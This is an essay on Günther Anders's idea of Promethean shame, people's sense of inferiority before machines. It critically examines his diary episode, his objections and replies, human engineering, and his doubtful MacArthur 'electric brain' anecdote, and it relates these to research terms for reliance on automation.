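# Promethean shame and human deference to superior machines

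## Günther Anders and the terms of the debate

Promethean shame is the shame people feel at falling short of the quality of things they have made. The philosopher Günther Anders (1902–1992) coined the term in a 1942 diary entry and made it the subject of a long essay in 1956. He traced the shame to birth, because people are born through an old and uncontrolled process, while engineers calculate a machine down to its last part. The name comes from Prometheus, the Titan of Greek myth who stole fire from the gods for humankind. Anders used Prometheus to stand for human beings as makers, who he thought had started to rank themselves below their own products.

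Researchers who study how people work with automated systems have their own terms for taking a machine's advice too readily or not readily enough. These terms describe behaviour, whereas Anders described a feeling.

Anders studied philosophy under Edmund Husserl and Martin Heidegger and finished his dissertation in 1923. Husserl founded phenomenology, a method of describing experience just as a person has it. Anders was an assimilated German Jew. According to the historian Harold Marcuse's short biography in *Günther Anders on the Web*, he left for Paris in 1933 and for the United States in 1936, where he took menial jobs. The lecture *A Philosopher at Odd Jobs. Günther Anders' Exil in Los Angeles* covers his years in California, which began in 1939. He worked there on a cannery production line and on the cleaning crew of Hollywood's largest costume rental house. He returned to Europe in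 1950, settled in Vienna, finished his main book there and became a prominent opponent of nuclear weapons.

The theory draws on Anders's own factory work. Pollman, in *On the Asynchronicity of Günther Anders*, traces the essay's passages on the assembly line to the shame Anders had felt in his own jobs, that of a worker who fails in front of the machine and no longer knows what to do with himself. But there is a plainer explanation for that shame. Anders was a doctor of philosophy who counted in California as an enemy alien and an unskilled worker, which gave him reasons to feel small that had nothing to do with machines.

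### The book and its translations

C. H. Beck in Munich published Anders's *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen* in 1956, with a subtitle meaning "On the Soul in the Age of the Second Industrial Revolution". The main title literally means "the antiquatedness of the human being", and the book is now called *The Obsolescence of the Human* in English. Anders dedicated it to his father, the psychologist William Stern, who had tried to defend the idea of the person against a psychology that left it out. Anders thought his father had looked for the danger in the wrong place. He wrote that the way people actually treat one another turns them into things, and that scientific theories about people have little to do with it. Philosophers use the term "reification" for treating a person as a thing or coming to see oneself as one.

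The first of the book's four essays, "On Promethean Shame", takes up about seventy-five pages. "The World as Phantom and Matrix" deals with radio and television, which deliver a ready-made picture of the world into the home. A shorter essay interprets Samuel Beckett's play *Waiting for Godot*. The last essay, "On the Bomb and the Roots of Our Apocalypse Blindness", is about nuclear weapons, whose effects nobody can picture. Anders tries to explain why people who know about these weapons are so little alarmed by them.

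Anders did not plan the essays as a whole. Pollman quotes a letter to the philosopher Herbert Marcuse in which Anders called the book "cobbled together", and several parts go back to his years in America. He described his method as "occasional philosophy", a cross between metaphysics and journalism that starts from something particular in the present and moves to general questions. The essays are connected by the question of how technology shapes people before they have had a chance to do anything with it. Anders insisted that the answer does not vary with continent, political system or class.

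Writing for a socialist readership in *Prometheanism & Human Obsolescence*, Dawsey (2026) objects that Anders makes mechanisation the source of the shame and neglects capital, competition and profit. The disagreement affects where to look for evidence. If Anders is right, shame before machines should appear among managers and shoppers as well as factory workers. If the cause is who owns the machines and what they use them for, it should appear mainly where a machine threatens someone's livelihood.

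For a long time, few English readers had access to the argument. Christopher John Müller translated part of the first volume in 2016, including much or all of the essay on shame. Fuchs relied on that version in *Günther Anders' Undiscovered Critical Theory of Technology* and noted that the whole book had never appeared in English. The University of Minnesota Press published Müller's complete translation of the first volume, which he edited with Christian Dries, in December 2025, nearly seventy years after the German original. The publisher advertised it as "eerily predictive" of current debates on automation, global warming and artificial intelligence, in a description reposted on the blog Progressive Geographies (*Günther Anders, The Obsolescence of the Human*, 2025).

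Interest in Anders had been growing for years, as Dawsey points out, and translations of his other writings had prepared readers for the full book. Its publication prompted more reviews and comment. RealClearBooks' *The Best Books of 2025* (2025) included the translation and rated Anders's analysis above any current writing on AI. Public Discourse (2026) welcomed it with the Psalmist's question, "what is man?" The Political Theology Network held a symposium of essays. Readers clearly recognise something in the phrase "Promethean shame", but reviewers' responses are weak evidence that people in general have the feeling.

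### The gap and the shame

Promethean shame is easily confused with another of Anders's ideas, the Promethean gap, which is the distance between what people can produce and what they can imagine, feel and answer for. The German word for the gap, *Gefälle*, means a slope, and translators also write "gradient" or "discrepancy". In his account, making runs ahead of imagining, doing ahead of feeling, knowledge ahead of conscience, and the manufactured device ahead of the human body. People can build a hydrogen bomb but cannot picture what it would do, and they can bomb hundreds of thousands of people but cannot mourn or regret that many deaths. Marx had already described how ideas lag behind economic conditions, and Anders regarded that as one case of a much wider pattern.

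The gap is a failure to imagine or feel what one has made, while the shame is a feeling about oneself. A story in Anders's introduction helps to separate them. The American press had reported on a bomber pilot who helped destroy cities during the war and afterwards tried to take in what he had done. He could not, and fled to a monastery. A year later the papers quoted him as saying, "I still don't get it." He suffers from the gap, but nothing in the story suggests that he felt inferior to his aircraft. Someone else might fully understand what a calculating machine does and still feel ashamed beside it.

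The Promethean gap and Promethean shame overlap in Anders's account of the body. He ranks the body last among the lagging human capacities, calling it the most shamefaced straggler of all, and his essay on shame begins with it. This overlap has misled good readers. Fuchs explains the gap as a "confusion of creator and creation", a phrase that Anders applies to the shame. Even Anders, in *The Obsolescence of Man, Volume II* (1980), described "Promethean Shame" as the chapter in which he had exposed the weakness of the human imagination. The distinction matters for interpreting evidence. A finding that people cannot foresee the consequences of a technology would support the gap, but it would not show whether anyone feels inferior to the technology.

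### Exaggeration as a method

Anders warns in his introduction that some of his descriptions are exaggerations. He defends them by comparison with the microscope and the telescope, which reveal the truth about things invisible to the naked eye by enlarging them. He argues that refusing to exaggerate in such cases means giving up on knowing.

Anders explains why the human soul is a case of this kind by returning to the gap. Machines change quickly and people slowly, so the attitudes that would suit a world of machines are still half formed. Some may never take shape, and an observer can only infer them from panic or other disturbed behaviour, as with the pilot. To make these attitudes visible, Anders describes people as if they had already completed the change they are struggling to make. He admits that this risks passing off caricatures as portraits, but adds that exaggeration is already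 taking place in earnest in his own age through what he calls human engineering, the reshaping of the human body and its reactions to meet the requirements of machines.

The comparison with the microscope is slightly too generous to Anders. A microscope enlarges what is already there, while Anders, by his own account, also completes what is unfinished, which is closer to forecasting. This affects how his claim can be tested. If Promethean shame exists but is faint, careful observation should detect some of it now. If it is only a tendency, a single survey settles very little, and researchers would have to look for growth, with more shame among people who work beside better machines, or more of it as the machines improve. In either case, finding that most people feel no such shame would not refute Anders, since he never claimed that most people already did. But a defender who treats every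 null result as a sign that the change is still under way is no longer making a claim that evidence could test.

Anders himself later came to doubt his theory. In a footnote to the introduction of the second volume, he imagined ticket agents taking back work that machines had been doing. He wrote that he had never encountered the shame such people might be expected to feel at working at the level of a machine, or less efficiently than one, and that it possibly did not exist. He added that he had perhaps presented a postulate as a fact a quarter of a century earlier, and that the theory would perhaps have to be withdrawn.

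Even if nobody could prove that people feel this shame, Anders would still speak of shame in the sense of humiliation. The English text is a translation from the Spanish, so the wording needs some caution, but it seems clear enough that he is retreating from a claim about what people feel, which evidence could test. He falls back on the view that their situation is humiliating whether or not they feel it, which is a moral judgment that no experiment could overturn.

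### Words for relying on machines

The research vocabulary is drier and much easier to apply. An example is a driver going to a friend's house with a navigation app on the dashboard.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. For example, a driver might pass a sign saying that a bridge is closed, glance at the route on the screen and keep going.

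*Overreliance* means accepting a machine's output when it is wrong. The bridge really is closed, and she has driven twenty minutes to a barrier because she followed the app.

*Under-reliance* means rejecting a machine's output when it is right. A week later the app routes her around an accident. She remembers the bridge, takes her usual road and sits in traffic for an hour.

*Deference* means replacing one's own judgment with another's because of who or what gives it. A driver defers to a navigation app if she gives up her own view of the best road simply because the app shows a different one. If a passenger had suggested the same turn, she would have asked why.

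If a driver gets directions from a machine, nobody can diagnose overreliance or under-reliance without knowing which road was open, because both terms depend on the right answer. Deference depends on her reason for turning, so she may defer to the machine and still arrive early. Automation bias is a tendency that shows over many trips, so one trip is weak evidence of it.

None of these definitions mentions shame or any other feeling. The driver may follow the app because she is tired and a wrong turn would matter little. She may believe that it finds routes better than she does, and mind this no more than she minds that a calculator is better at long division. Or she may feel small beside it, but even then she is probably ashamed of her own poor sense of direction, a failing many other people do not have. The driver Anders had in mind would be ashamed of being the kind of creature that finds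 its way by eyesight and memory, born with whatever powers it happens to have, when an engineer could have built something better. Her route would look the same on a map in every one of these cases, which raises the question of whether the behaviour these terms describe shows the feeling Anders described.

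## Ashamed of being born rather than made

Anders coined the phrase "Promethean shame" in a diary entry dated 11 March 1942, which describes a guided tour of a technical exhibition in California. His companion, whom he calls T., behaved so oddly that Anders watched him instead of the machines. Whenever one of the more complicated machines started to work, T. lowered his eyes and fell silent. He also kept his hands behind his back. T. seemed to Anders to be ashamed of having brought these heavy, clumsy and obsolete tools among machines that worked so precisely. T. said nothing during the whole tour and spoke again only long after they had left.

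Anders first writes that T. behaved "as if he were ashamed", then decides that the phrase is too timid, because the behaviour allows only one reading. T. accepted the machines as models, superiors and members of a higher class of being. They were to him what figures of authority, or a higher social circle, had been to his ancestors. A farmhand in a landowner's drawing room might stare at the carpet and hide his hands in the same way, although nobody has reproached him, because he accepts that the landowner ranks above him. Anders counts even T.'s silence as evidence of shame, because someone who is ashamed wants to hide, and talking would have drawn attention to T.

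Anders concludes a great deal from one man's posture on one morning. Many people walk round exhibitions with their hands behind their backs. T. may have been bored or tired or, three months after Pearl Harbor, thinking about what such machines were for. He may have felt ignorant next to Anders, who had a doctorate in philosophy, but that would be shame before a person rather than a machine. Anders does not report asking him. In the entry for 15 March he even allows that T. may never have put his disappointment into words, yet in the same sentence he supposes that T. regards his human origin as a kind of original sin.

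### Why birth counts as a low origin

Anders thinks that T.'s shame about his hands goes back to where they came from, although their clumsiness would be enough to explain it. He argues that because birth, unlike the making of a machine, is not calculated, anyone who admires things for being calculated will see it as an inferior way of coming into existence. Anyone who is ashamed of his origin will also be ashamed of its faulty and inescapable result, himself.

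This contempt for birth changes the meaning of "low birth", which used to mean having parents of low rank. Anders writes that in T.'s eyes birth is low simply because it is birth, so a duke's is as low as a farmhand's. He also puns on "natural son", the old term for a child born outside marriage, by saying that T. feels like one among legitimate products.

The verses that open the essay express the same feeling more crudely. The speaker addresses cogwheels and wishes he were one of them, because then nobody would learn who his parents were, or that he had once swum in a womb like a fish. Anders presents the verses as a translation from the "Molussian industrial hymns", but he had made up Molussia, so they illustrate his idea but are not evidence for it.

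T.'s behaviour shows at most that he was ashamed of himself. He may well have hidden his hands because he thought badly of them, but nothing he did that morning had to do with birth. Anders supplied that connection. In his endnotes, he traces his theory of shame back to a work of 1930, later published in French as *Pathologie de la liberté* ("The Pathology of Freedom"). *Promethean Shame as the Hidden Instrumentum Redemptionis Humanae*, an article on his early writings, describes the idea that human beings find they belong to the natural world and are not the product of their own freedom, and feel ashamed when they realise that they did not cause themselves. Anders thus had a theory of shame about one's origin twelve years before he watched T. at the exhibition, and in 1942 he added machines to it. His reading of T. may still be right, but T.'s behaviour is not independent evidence for the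 theory.

### Pride, shame, and the exchange of maker and made

Anders knew that contempt for birth was much older than industry. In an endnote he writes that religions tend to free their founders, such as Moses, from the blemish of having been born. He regards the indignation at theories of evolution as a last echo of that religious feeling. The philosopher Johann Gottlieb Fichte, writing in the age of the French Revolution, gave the contempt a political form with his doctrine of an "I" that posits itself. Anders reads this as a philosopher's portrait of the self-made man. The doctrine was aimed at the aristocracy, whose privileges came from birth. "Self-made" had nothing to do with engineering and meant being an independent citizen of a state that the citizens had made.

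He calls this older attitude Promethean pride, the pride of owing everything, including oneself, to oneself alone. In the diary entry for 13 March, he writes that remnants of it survive but that it is no longer typical. In his account, Prometheus has won so completely that he has begun to feel inferior and wretched when faced with his own work, and he asks "Who am I, anyway?" like a court dwarf among his own machines.

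The proud, self-made man and the ashamed man, T., are easy to confuse because both would like to be products. The self-made man wants this because he resents owing his existence to God, nature or anybody else. T. would not object to having a maker. In Anders's account, he is troubled that nobody made him, which leaves him below everything made in a factory.

In the next day's entry, Anders borrows an idea from Augustine's *Confessions*. Augustine condemned people who worship a created thing and so give it the honour that belongs to its creator. Anders calls this the exchange of maker and made, and he thinks T. commits a version of it by ranking the made above the maker. But he notes that for Augustine, human beings are themselves creatures, and the honour they misdirect belongs to God. At the exhibition the human being appears only as a maker, so the honour he gives to machines is honour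 he owes to himself. Anders therefore describes the mistake as self-degradation, where a theologian might have looked for arrogance. He illustrates it with another Molussian invention, the god Bamba, who created the mountains and then made himself invisible because he was ashamed of not being one of them.

Bamba had at least made the mountains, whereas T. had presumably made none of the machines on show. The people Anders read his diary to soon asked who had made the machines.

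### Three objections and his replies

The first objection is that the shame is absurd, because we made these machines and should naturally be proud of them. It makes no sense for a producer to be ashamed in front of his product. Anders replies that only the few researchers, inventors and experts who really understand the machines could say "we" made them. The other 99 per cent of people, he says, did not make them and find them strange. Factory workers did help, but each performs such small operations that the finished product doesn't show what they contributed, and Anders thinks people can be proud only of work that bears their traces. Most people meet machines as goods they can or cannot afford, and he calls the shopping street a permanent exhibition of what one does not have.

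Anders then describes a man who sees a computing machine at work for the first time. The man shakes his head and whispers, "My God, what *it* can do!" Anders thinks only an invented buffoon would exclaim at what fine fellows we are to have built it. The man feels thoroughly uncomfortable in his own skin, and Anders writes that half of this feeling is a shudder at the machine and the other half is shame.

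This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that people must be proud of machines, but it gives little reason to think they are ashamed. Anders made up the whispering man, just as he says others made up the buffoon, and the man's words express astonishment at the machine without any judgment on himself. People can also be proud of things they had no part in, as football supporters are of their teams. In the shopping street example, a man who is ashamed that he cannot afford a refrigerator is ashamed of being poor, and he would stop being ashamed if he earned more.

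The reply also damages Anders's own case. Maker and made can exchange places only if people made the machines, and he has now said that 99 per cent of them did not. Grigenti, in *Günther Anders*, summarises the shame as what a person feels before the high quality of objects he has constructed himself. By Anders's figure, very few people could feel that. If Anders answered that humanity made the machines and each person feels the shame on humanity's behalf, he would also have to let individuals feel pride on humanity's behalf, and he has just called the man who does so a buffoon. The argument about birth survives this better than the argument from Augustine, because a person can wish that someone had built him without having built a machine himself.

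Anders accepts that nobody may well ever have observed Promethean shame, and gives two reasons. First, the kinds of shame we know best arise between people, so somebody is usually there to notice when the conversation falters. When a person is ashamed in front of a thing, there is usually no such witness. Second, people hide their shame. Someone who is ashamed wants to disappear but cannot, and he becomes ashamed that his shame shows, so the feeling grows by itself. To end this, he stops hiding his flaw and hides his shame instead, by pretending not to care or by behaving outrageously. Anders compares him to someone in a torn dress who carries on as though the tear were not there. He explains the bikini in the same way, attributing it to Americans' horror of still seeming puritanical.

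The psychology is believable, and most people know somebody who jokes most about what hurts them most. But it makes the evidence much harder to interpret. At the exhibition, lowered eyes and silence were the signs of shame. If a visitor who shrugs and walks past the machines might also be ashamed, the theory is open to the charge that nothing could refute it. The first reason also fits the diary badly, because T. did have a witness, who was watching him closely.

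Anders says that an observer usually has to infer the shame from behaviour, unless the person notices it in himself. Someone who has noticed it can report it, perhaps more readily on an anonymous questionnaire than to a philosopher in person.

The third objection is that T.'s shame, even if real, was just another symptom of reification, which people had already discussed to the point of tedium. Anders answers that T. is ashamed of not being a thing, which is the opposite of being ashamed of having become one. For this reason Anders rejected the name "thing-shame", which he had considered at first.

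Anders distinguishes three stages. People first become things in the way others treat them. Later they accept that things are superior and approve of their own transformation. Finally, this approval becomes second nature, and they feel inferior without having to judge themselves so. Anders believes that T. had reached this last stage and had "deserted" to the side of the machines, so that he despised himself as they would despise him if they could. Political Theology's *promethean speculations* points out that people ordinarily call a thing obsolete when it no longer serves human ends. Someone who finds his own hands obsolete must be judging them by a different standard, which Anders thinks T. took from the machines. An endnote compares this with politics, where Anders had seen threatened people adopt the standards and even the feelings of those who threatened them.

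This is the best of his three replies because it separates two complaints that sound alike. A warehouse worker who says "they treat me like a robot" is protesting against reification, and he still thinks a person deserves better. If he says "I wish I were as reliable as the robot", he has accepted the robot as his standard. The first complaint is not evidence of Promethean shame, and someone who makes it sincerely has probably not deserted.

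Anders's example of the second attitude is make-up. Young women, he writes, will not appear in public without it, and they feel well groomed only when they have turned themselves as far as possible into finished goods. Fingernails are "impossible" in an office, or even in a kitchen, until they have the same dead, polished surface as the appliances the fingers have to handle. Older forms of adornment such as jewellery, he argues, bring out the beauty of a living body, whereas make-up gives the body the beauty of a manufactured object.

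Makeup is a weak example of Promethean shame. Women painted their faces thousands of years before kitchen appliances existed, and a typist with unpainted nails in the 1950s had reason to worry about her employer's opinion. If she was ashamed, it was most likely before other people rather than her typewriter, because people had set the standard and could enforce it.

### What Anders means by shame

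A fourth objection was that "shame" is only a metaphor here, because real shame is always felt before some authority whose gaze we fear, and machines have no eyes. Anders had to define shame, his central term, to answer this. He considered it the most serious objection and devoted the last thirty pages of the essay to it.

Anders defines shame as an act in which a person turns towards himself and tries to identify with what he finds. The attempt always fails because he finds something that he both is and is not: "I am it, and yet I am not." Since he cannot resolve the contradiction, the act decays into a restless state that seems to keep starting again.

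Shame also concerns both a flaw and an authority before which the person is ashamed. Anders calls the authority the *coram*, Latin for "in the presence of". The person turns away from the authority and wants above all not to be seen by it.

Anders explains this with a man who has a hunched back. In one sense the hump is only something the man has. But people also are their bodies, so he cannot escape being the one with the hump. The authority that judges him is a kind of tribunal that decides how human beings ought to look. He belongs to it and agrees with its standard, so he can't simply ignore its verdict.

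Anders says that the man is ashamed precisely of what he cannot help. A moralist will tell him that he need not be ashamed because he cannot help it, but he has told himself this countless times and it has never worked. Human beings claim unlimited freedom, and sooner or later they come up against something in themselves that they never chose, such as a body, a sex or an origin. Anders calls whatever comes to a person along with existence itself the "ontic dowry", and for him shame is the collision between this dowry and the claim to freedom. It is more than sadness about one's limits, which would come afterwards.

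Birth fits this definition very well, since nobody can help having been born. But the definition describes a man who claims unlimited freedom and resents his dowry. That is the proud self-made man, and Anders has said that T. is nothing like him.

To repair this, Anders reverses the definition. He describes a shy child who hides in its mother's skirts when a stranger asks its name. Until then the child has simply been part of its family, and now it suddenly has to stand out as an individual. It is ashamed of having to be an "I", and Anders suspects that such shame is older and more common than the other kind.

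Anders applies the reversal to the assembly line. He declares that the worker Charlie Chaplin plays in *Modern Times* no longer exists. That worker goes on making the machine's movements after he has left it, and is horrified to find that he has become a part. The modern worker wants to run smoothly as a part, and as long as he succeeds he hardly notices himself. When his nose itches, he starts to daydream, or his hand misses a movement, he becomes aware of himself again as the leftover that spoiled the work. He cannot identify with this leftover, because a moment ago he was part of the machine, but he cannot disown it either, and this is the contradiction the definition requires.

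Anders concedes that shame really breaks out when somebody operates a machine and fails, not when somebody merely looks at machines, as T. did. By his own account, then, the exhibition that gave the theory its name is not a full case of the feeling. The failed operator is a better case, but factories have foremen, and a worker may be ashamed before the foreman rather than the machine. To know whether he is ashamed before the machine, one would have to find him still ashamed when no other person could see the mistake.

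Anders answers the objection about eyes by arguing that, before people start to theorise, they feel that things look at them. Everyone understands poets who write of the moon gazing down. He suggests trying to imagine in earnest that your mirror has never seen you, which is surprisingly eerie. So people first feel ashamed before something superior, and only then conclude that it sees them.

Anders did not need to go so far, because an endnote offers a simpler answer. He remarks there that the authority before whom we feel ashamed is often ourselves. The man with the hunched back is among those who condemn him for it. In the same way, a worker who has adopted the machine's standard can condemn himself by it, even if the machine cannot see him.

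On metaphor, Anders argues that the word people choose for an inner state is part of that state. A patient who calls his pain "dull" is describing it correctly, and a doctor who objected that only knives are dull would be ridiculous. The argument is fair, and if people who work with machines chose the word "shame" without prompting, that would count in favour of the theory. But Anders chose the word, not T.

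### Telling it from other feelings

Several other feelings can make people look away from a machine or speak badly of themselves. A translator might spend a morning on a difficult page, then see a program translate it in seconds and think the program's version is better.

She may feel *envy* of the program's speed, or of the licence that a colleague's agency pays for. Envy is about something another has and she lacks, and she could feel it without thinking less of herself. Envious people also tend to keep looking at what they want, whereas T. lowered his eyes.

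If she is worrying about next month's rent, the feeling is *fear*. It concerns what may happen to her, and a long contract would relieve it. The shudder of the man in front of the computing machine is also fear, or something close to it, and Anders is right to distinguish it from the man's shame.

If she sends off the program's version as her own and charges for a morning's work, she has done something wrong and has a reason for *guilt*. She can own up and return the money. Anders argues that even a wrongdoer's shame is about being the person who did the deed. As evidence, he observes that people feel ashamed when falsely accused, since their accusers see them as the culprit. Shame at having been born is an extreme case of shame without guilt, because nobody does anything to bring about his own birth.

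*Embarrassment* is what she feels when she mistranslates a word in a meeting and the laptop on the table displays the right one. She blushes, and by the evening she is telling it as a funny story. Anders does not distinguish embarrassment from shame. Many people would call his shy child and his nervous public speaker bashful or embarrassed. These examples also fit poorly with his claim that shame never ends, because the child will usually come out from behind its mother. A researcher who used the word as broadly as Anders does could count any blush as shame.

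*Low self-esteem* is the hardest to separate from Promethean shame. A translator with low self-esteem has a settled poor opinion of herself, as a translator or in general, usually formed by comparing herself with other people. Anders blurs the line when he writes that people feel inferior to their devices. But his reason is that human beings make wretched raw material for machine parts, which applies to gifted people as much as to anyone else.

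The philosopher Max Scheler argued in *Über Scham und Schamgefühl* ("On Shame and the Feeling of Shame"), an essay published in 1933 after his death, that only a being with both a spirit and a body can feel shame, so neither a god nor an animal can. Anders's view is close to this, since both men find shame where a person comes up against a body that he is and yet is not. But Scheler thought that shame protects a person's worth as an individual, so a person must already have some sense of that worth to feel ashamed. A model posing for a painter, for example, feels no shame while he looks at her as a model, but begins to feel it when she notices that he is looking at her as a particular woman.

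By Scheler's test, T. as Anders describes him is hardly ashamed. He judges and despises himself entirely by the machines' standards, so he has no worth of his own left to protect, and "self-contempt" would be a better word. The failing worker is a more convincing case, because he has not managed to stop being a person. For the translator, the test would be whether the feeling remains without its other possible causes. Suppose she has money in the bank and nothing to confess, is alone at her desk, and knows that she is the best translator in the city. If she reads the program's page and is still ashamed, and is ashamed of having a mind that nobody designed, then she has the feeling Anders meant.

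## How Anders gets from shame to obedience to machines

Anders thinks that people who are ashamed in front of machines go over to the machines' side instead of avoiding them the way they might avoid a party where they would feel badly dressed. They try to make themselves fit for the machines and in the end let the machines decide for them.

### The faulty construction

Anders calls this change of sides "desertion" to the camp of the devices, and he had already accused T. of it at the exhibition. His main example is an American air force instructor who told his cadets that the human being, as nature made him, was a "faulty construction" for the work ahead. Anders takes the remark from Robert Jungk's *Die Zukunft hat schon begonnen* ("The Future Has Already Begun"), a book about the United States, and it doesn't matter to him whether the instructor was joking. Since nobody constructed human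 beings, they can look badly constructed only to someone who already judges everything as a construction.

Anders readily admits that machines are stronger, faster and more precise than people, and that they calculate better. But he thinks the instructor has a more modern worry than being outperformed. The instructor sees the pilot as a part that fits badly into an aircraft. Engineers cannot even cut this part to size as they would raw material, because it already has the wrong shape.

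Anders imagines the instructor reversing the natural objection that living people can adapt while dead things are rigid. The instructor argues that things are free and people are not, because engineers rebuild the world of machines every day, whereas a rocket builder has practically the same body as a cave dweller. Icarus, the boy in the Greek myth who flew on wings of feathers and wax, would now fall because he failed, not because the wax did. If he could throw himself overboard as ballast, his wings could conquer the sky. Anders defines modern man as the saboteur of his own achievements.

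Anders compares one body with a whole industry. A single aircraft cannot redesign itself, and neither can its pilot. Engineers design the next aircraft, so they have the freedom that Anders attributes to things. He is right that tools change much faster than bodies, and this creates a problem when a pilot loses consciousness in a turn that the aircraft can survive.

In an endnote Anders adds a case from May 1956, when an American hydrogen bomb landed six kilometres from its target because the pilot had failed to operate a lever. According to Reuters, Thomas Power, who led the air force's research command, said that such things can happen when one is dealing with human beings. Anders thinks Power implied that people not only make mistakes but are out of place beside such perfect equipment. Power may have meant that, or he may just have been trying to get through an awkward question. Either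 way, he and the instructor were talking about pilots in general, and both could believe that pilots are the weakest part of an aircraft without feeling ashamed.

### Making the body fit

If people are faulty parts, somebody has to improve them. Anders describes this as the task of human engineering. To prepare for an aircraft that flies in freezing conditions, trainees go into an icing installation. For thin air they sit in a low-pressure chamber, and for violent turns they ride in a centrifuge. The trainers look for the most the body can bear, drill the trainee until that becomes more or less tolerable, then raise the limit slightly and begin again.

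Anders compares these trials to the rites by which a tribe admits young people to adulthood. The trainees are proud to have left childhood behind, and in this comparison the adults they hope to join are devices.

Anders objects that people now change themselves for the sake of their devices and so give up being their own measure. He calls this attitude "hybrid humility" because it combines the arrogance of remaking a human being with the humility of doing so to serve a machine. He doesn't object to changing the body as such. He insists that he isn't a "metaphysical conservative", since nature alters species too and nothing is good merely because it exists.

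The training also reverses supply and demand. Advertisers may talk people into wanting a product, but the people are still the ones who want it. In the centrifuge, Anders argues, the device has become the customer, and a person offers it his body. Whatever the device could do with a fitter operator seems technically "due", and what is due soon seems obligatory. A generation earlier, teachers had said that a gifted child must have every chance to develop. Anders thinks people now feel this about machines, which he calls "the gifted" of today. He suggests that much of the anger at people who protest against the hydrogen bomb is indignation that anyone would stop such a talented device from fulfilling its promise.

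This is the most important step in the argument because it turns a feeling into a duty. A pilot might be ashamed of blacking out and do nothing about it. He gets into the centrifuge because he also accepts that the aircraft ought to fly that fast. But he can accept this for ordinary reasons. Air forces wanted faster aircraft because their rivals were building them, and a pilot who blacks out may die. Jungk attributes much the same pressure on people to dependence and discipline, which don't require anyone to be ashamed of having been born. His modern pioneers work for enterprises they don't own, which test them for fitness, use them to the limit and discard them when they are no longer useful. He writes that free will has to count there as an unstable element.

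Human engineering as historically practiced also did much to adapt machines to people. During the Second World War, the psychologist Alphonse Chapanis noticed that bomber pilots were retracting the wheels after landing because the controls for wheels and flaps felt alike, and he had differently shaped knobs put on them. He had changed the device because people were unreliable, which Anders's instructor supposes one cannot ask. Jungk also knew of attempts to adapt machines to the human mind, though he thought they were still marginal.

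Anders is more convincing about the trainee's indifference. Asked what will become of him as a human being, the trainee answers "his business" and jerks a thumb over his shoulder, with no idea whom he means. Anders compares him to a patient who doesn't ask how ill he is, or even whether he is dying, because that is the doctor's business. Many people will recognise this patient. He defers completely because he thinks the question is somebody else's to answer, and he may feel no shame before the doctor.

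### Light bulbs and spare men

According to Anders, people are inferior to their products in a second way, because people perish and cannot be replaced. When a light bulb burns out, someone screws in another of the same model, and Anders suggests that the new bulb carries on the life of the old one. He calls this industrial reincarnation, and it ends only when the manufacturer stops making the model. He points out that, unlike the fire at the library of Alexandria, the Nazi book burnings of 1933 did not destroy a single page for good, because every page had hundreds or thousands of identical copies elsewhere.

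Anders admits that an employer can replace a worker in much the same way, since from the employer's point of view there are always "spare men". But when the replacement says "I am I", he means himself, and the worker he replaced has no second copy. Humanists had treasured this uniqueness as what gives each person irreplaceable worth. Anders thinks people have begun to resent it as an unfair disadvantage, and he calls their resentment the "malaise of uniqueness".

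Anders cites a dying man he visited in a Californian hospital. The man said that none of us was much good, and when Anders asked what he meant, he replied, "Well... can they preserve us?" He was thinking of preserved fruit. He also complained that the doctors had no spare men, although there were spares for everything else. His last words were "Isn't it a shame?"

Anders tells this story to prove that he means shame literally. But in ordinary English, "isn't it a shame?" means "isn't it a pity?" The man was sorry to be dying and made a bitter joke about it. Anders must have known the idiom after fourteen years in America, and perhaps he enjoyed the double meaning, but the remark doesn't prove that the man felt ashamed.

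Anders finds wider evidence in the craze for pictures. He argues that people carry photographs partly to have copies of themselves, and that they worship film stars because a star exists in thousands of copies, like a brand of nail polish. But he concedes that it would be a "philosophical exaggeration", or simply untrue, to say that everyone positively wants to live in many copies.

Even if the malaise is common, it doesn't lead to obedience. Someone who wishes he had a spare copy of himself may buy a camera, but he has no reason to let the camera decide anything for him.

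### General MacArthur and the electric brain

Anders's one detailed case of a machine overruling a person comes from the Korean War, in which General Douglas MacArthur commanded the United Nations forces defending South Korea after the North invaded in June 1950. Anders says it had been an open secret worldwide for years that MacArthur proposed measures which might have started a third world war, and that others took the decision away from him. They gave it to an "electric brain" instead of making it themselves or giving it to people with better political, economic or moral qualifications. Anders writes that they had no special reason to distrust MacArthur's intelligence and passed him over only because his brain was human.

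The operators then "fed" the machine data on the American and enemy economies, to use the engineers' word, which Anders disliked. He argues that the machine could take only quantities. Lost lives and ruined countries could count only as profit or loss, and nobody could ask whether the war would be just. People who consulted the machine therefore gave up their own competence to decide, because they calculate so much worse than it does. They also gave up every question that calculation can't settle.

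After a few seconds the machine returned the answer that a wider war would lose money and be a catastrophe for the American economy. This was more humane than MacArthur's own proposal, and Anders calls it a great stroke of luck, perhaps for all humanity. He still considers the episode the worst defeat humanity had ever inflicted on itself, because people had put such a question to a thing and waited for its answer. In his view MacArthur had lost his standing as a responsible adult before the machine answered, and if it had approved his plan, he would have gone to war with a machine's permission.

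After leaving the army, MacArthur became, as Anders puts it, the president of an office-machine company. Anders suggests that a novelist could explain this only as revenge, because it was the one position from which the general could order machines about. Anders labels this part of the story "philosophy fiction" and leaves open whether he is still dealing in facts, a warning he does not attach to the part about the electric brain.

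### What happened in 1951

President Harry Truman dismissed MacArthur on 11 April 1951, and people made that decision from start to finish. After China entered the war in late 1950, MacArthur wanted to blockade its coast and bomb targets on its territory. Truman and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's senior military officers, refused to widen the war, but MacArthur kept contradicting them in public. On 5 April the Republican leader in the House of Representatives read out a letter from MacArthur saying there was no substitute for victory. Truman consulted his secretaries of state and defence and the Joint Chiefs before removing him. At the later Senate hearings, General Omar Bradley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said MacArthur's strategy would have meant the wrong war, at the wrong place, at the wrong time and with the wrong enemy.

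No computer plays a part in the well-known record of these events. The people with the political and military authority to overrule MacArthur did so, and Anders leaves them out of the story. He names no source for his version, although he gives one for the instructor's joke. Some office in Washington may have used a computer to work out what a wider war would cost, and a rumour may have grown from that, but the president would not have had to obey such a calculation.

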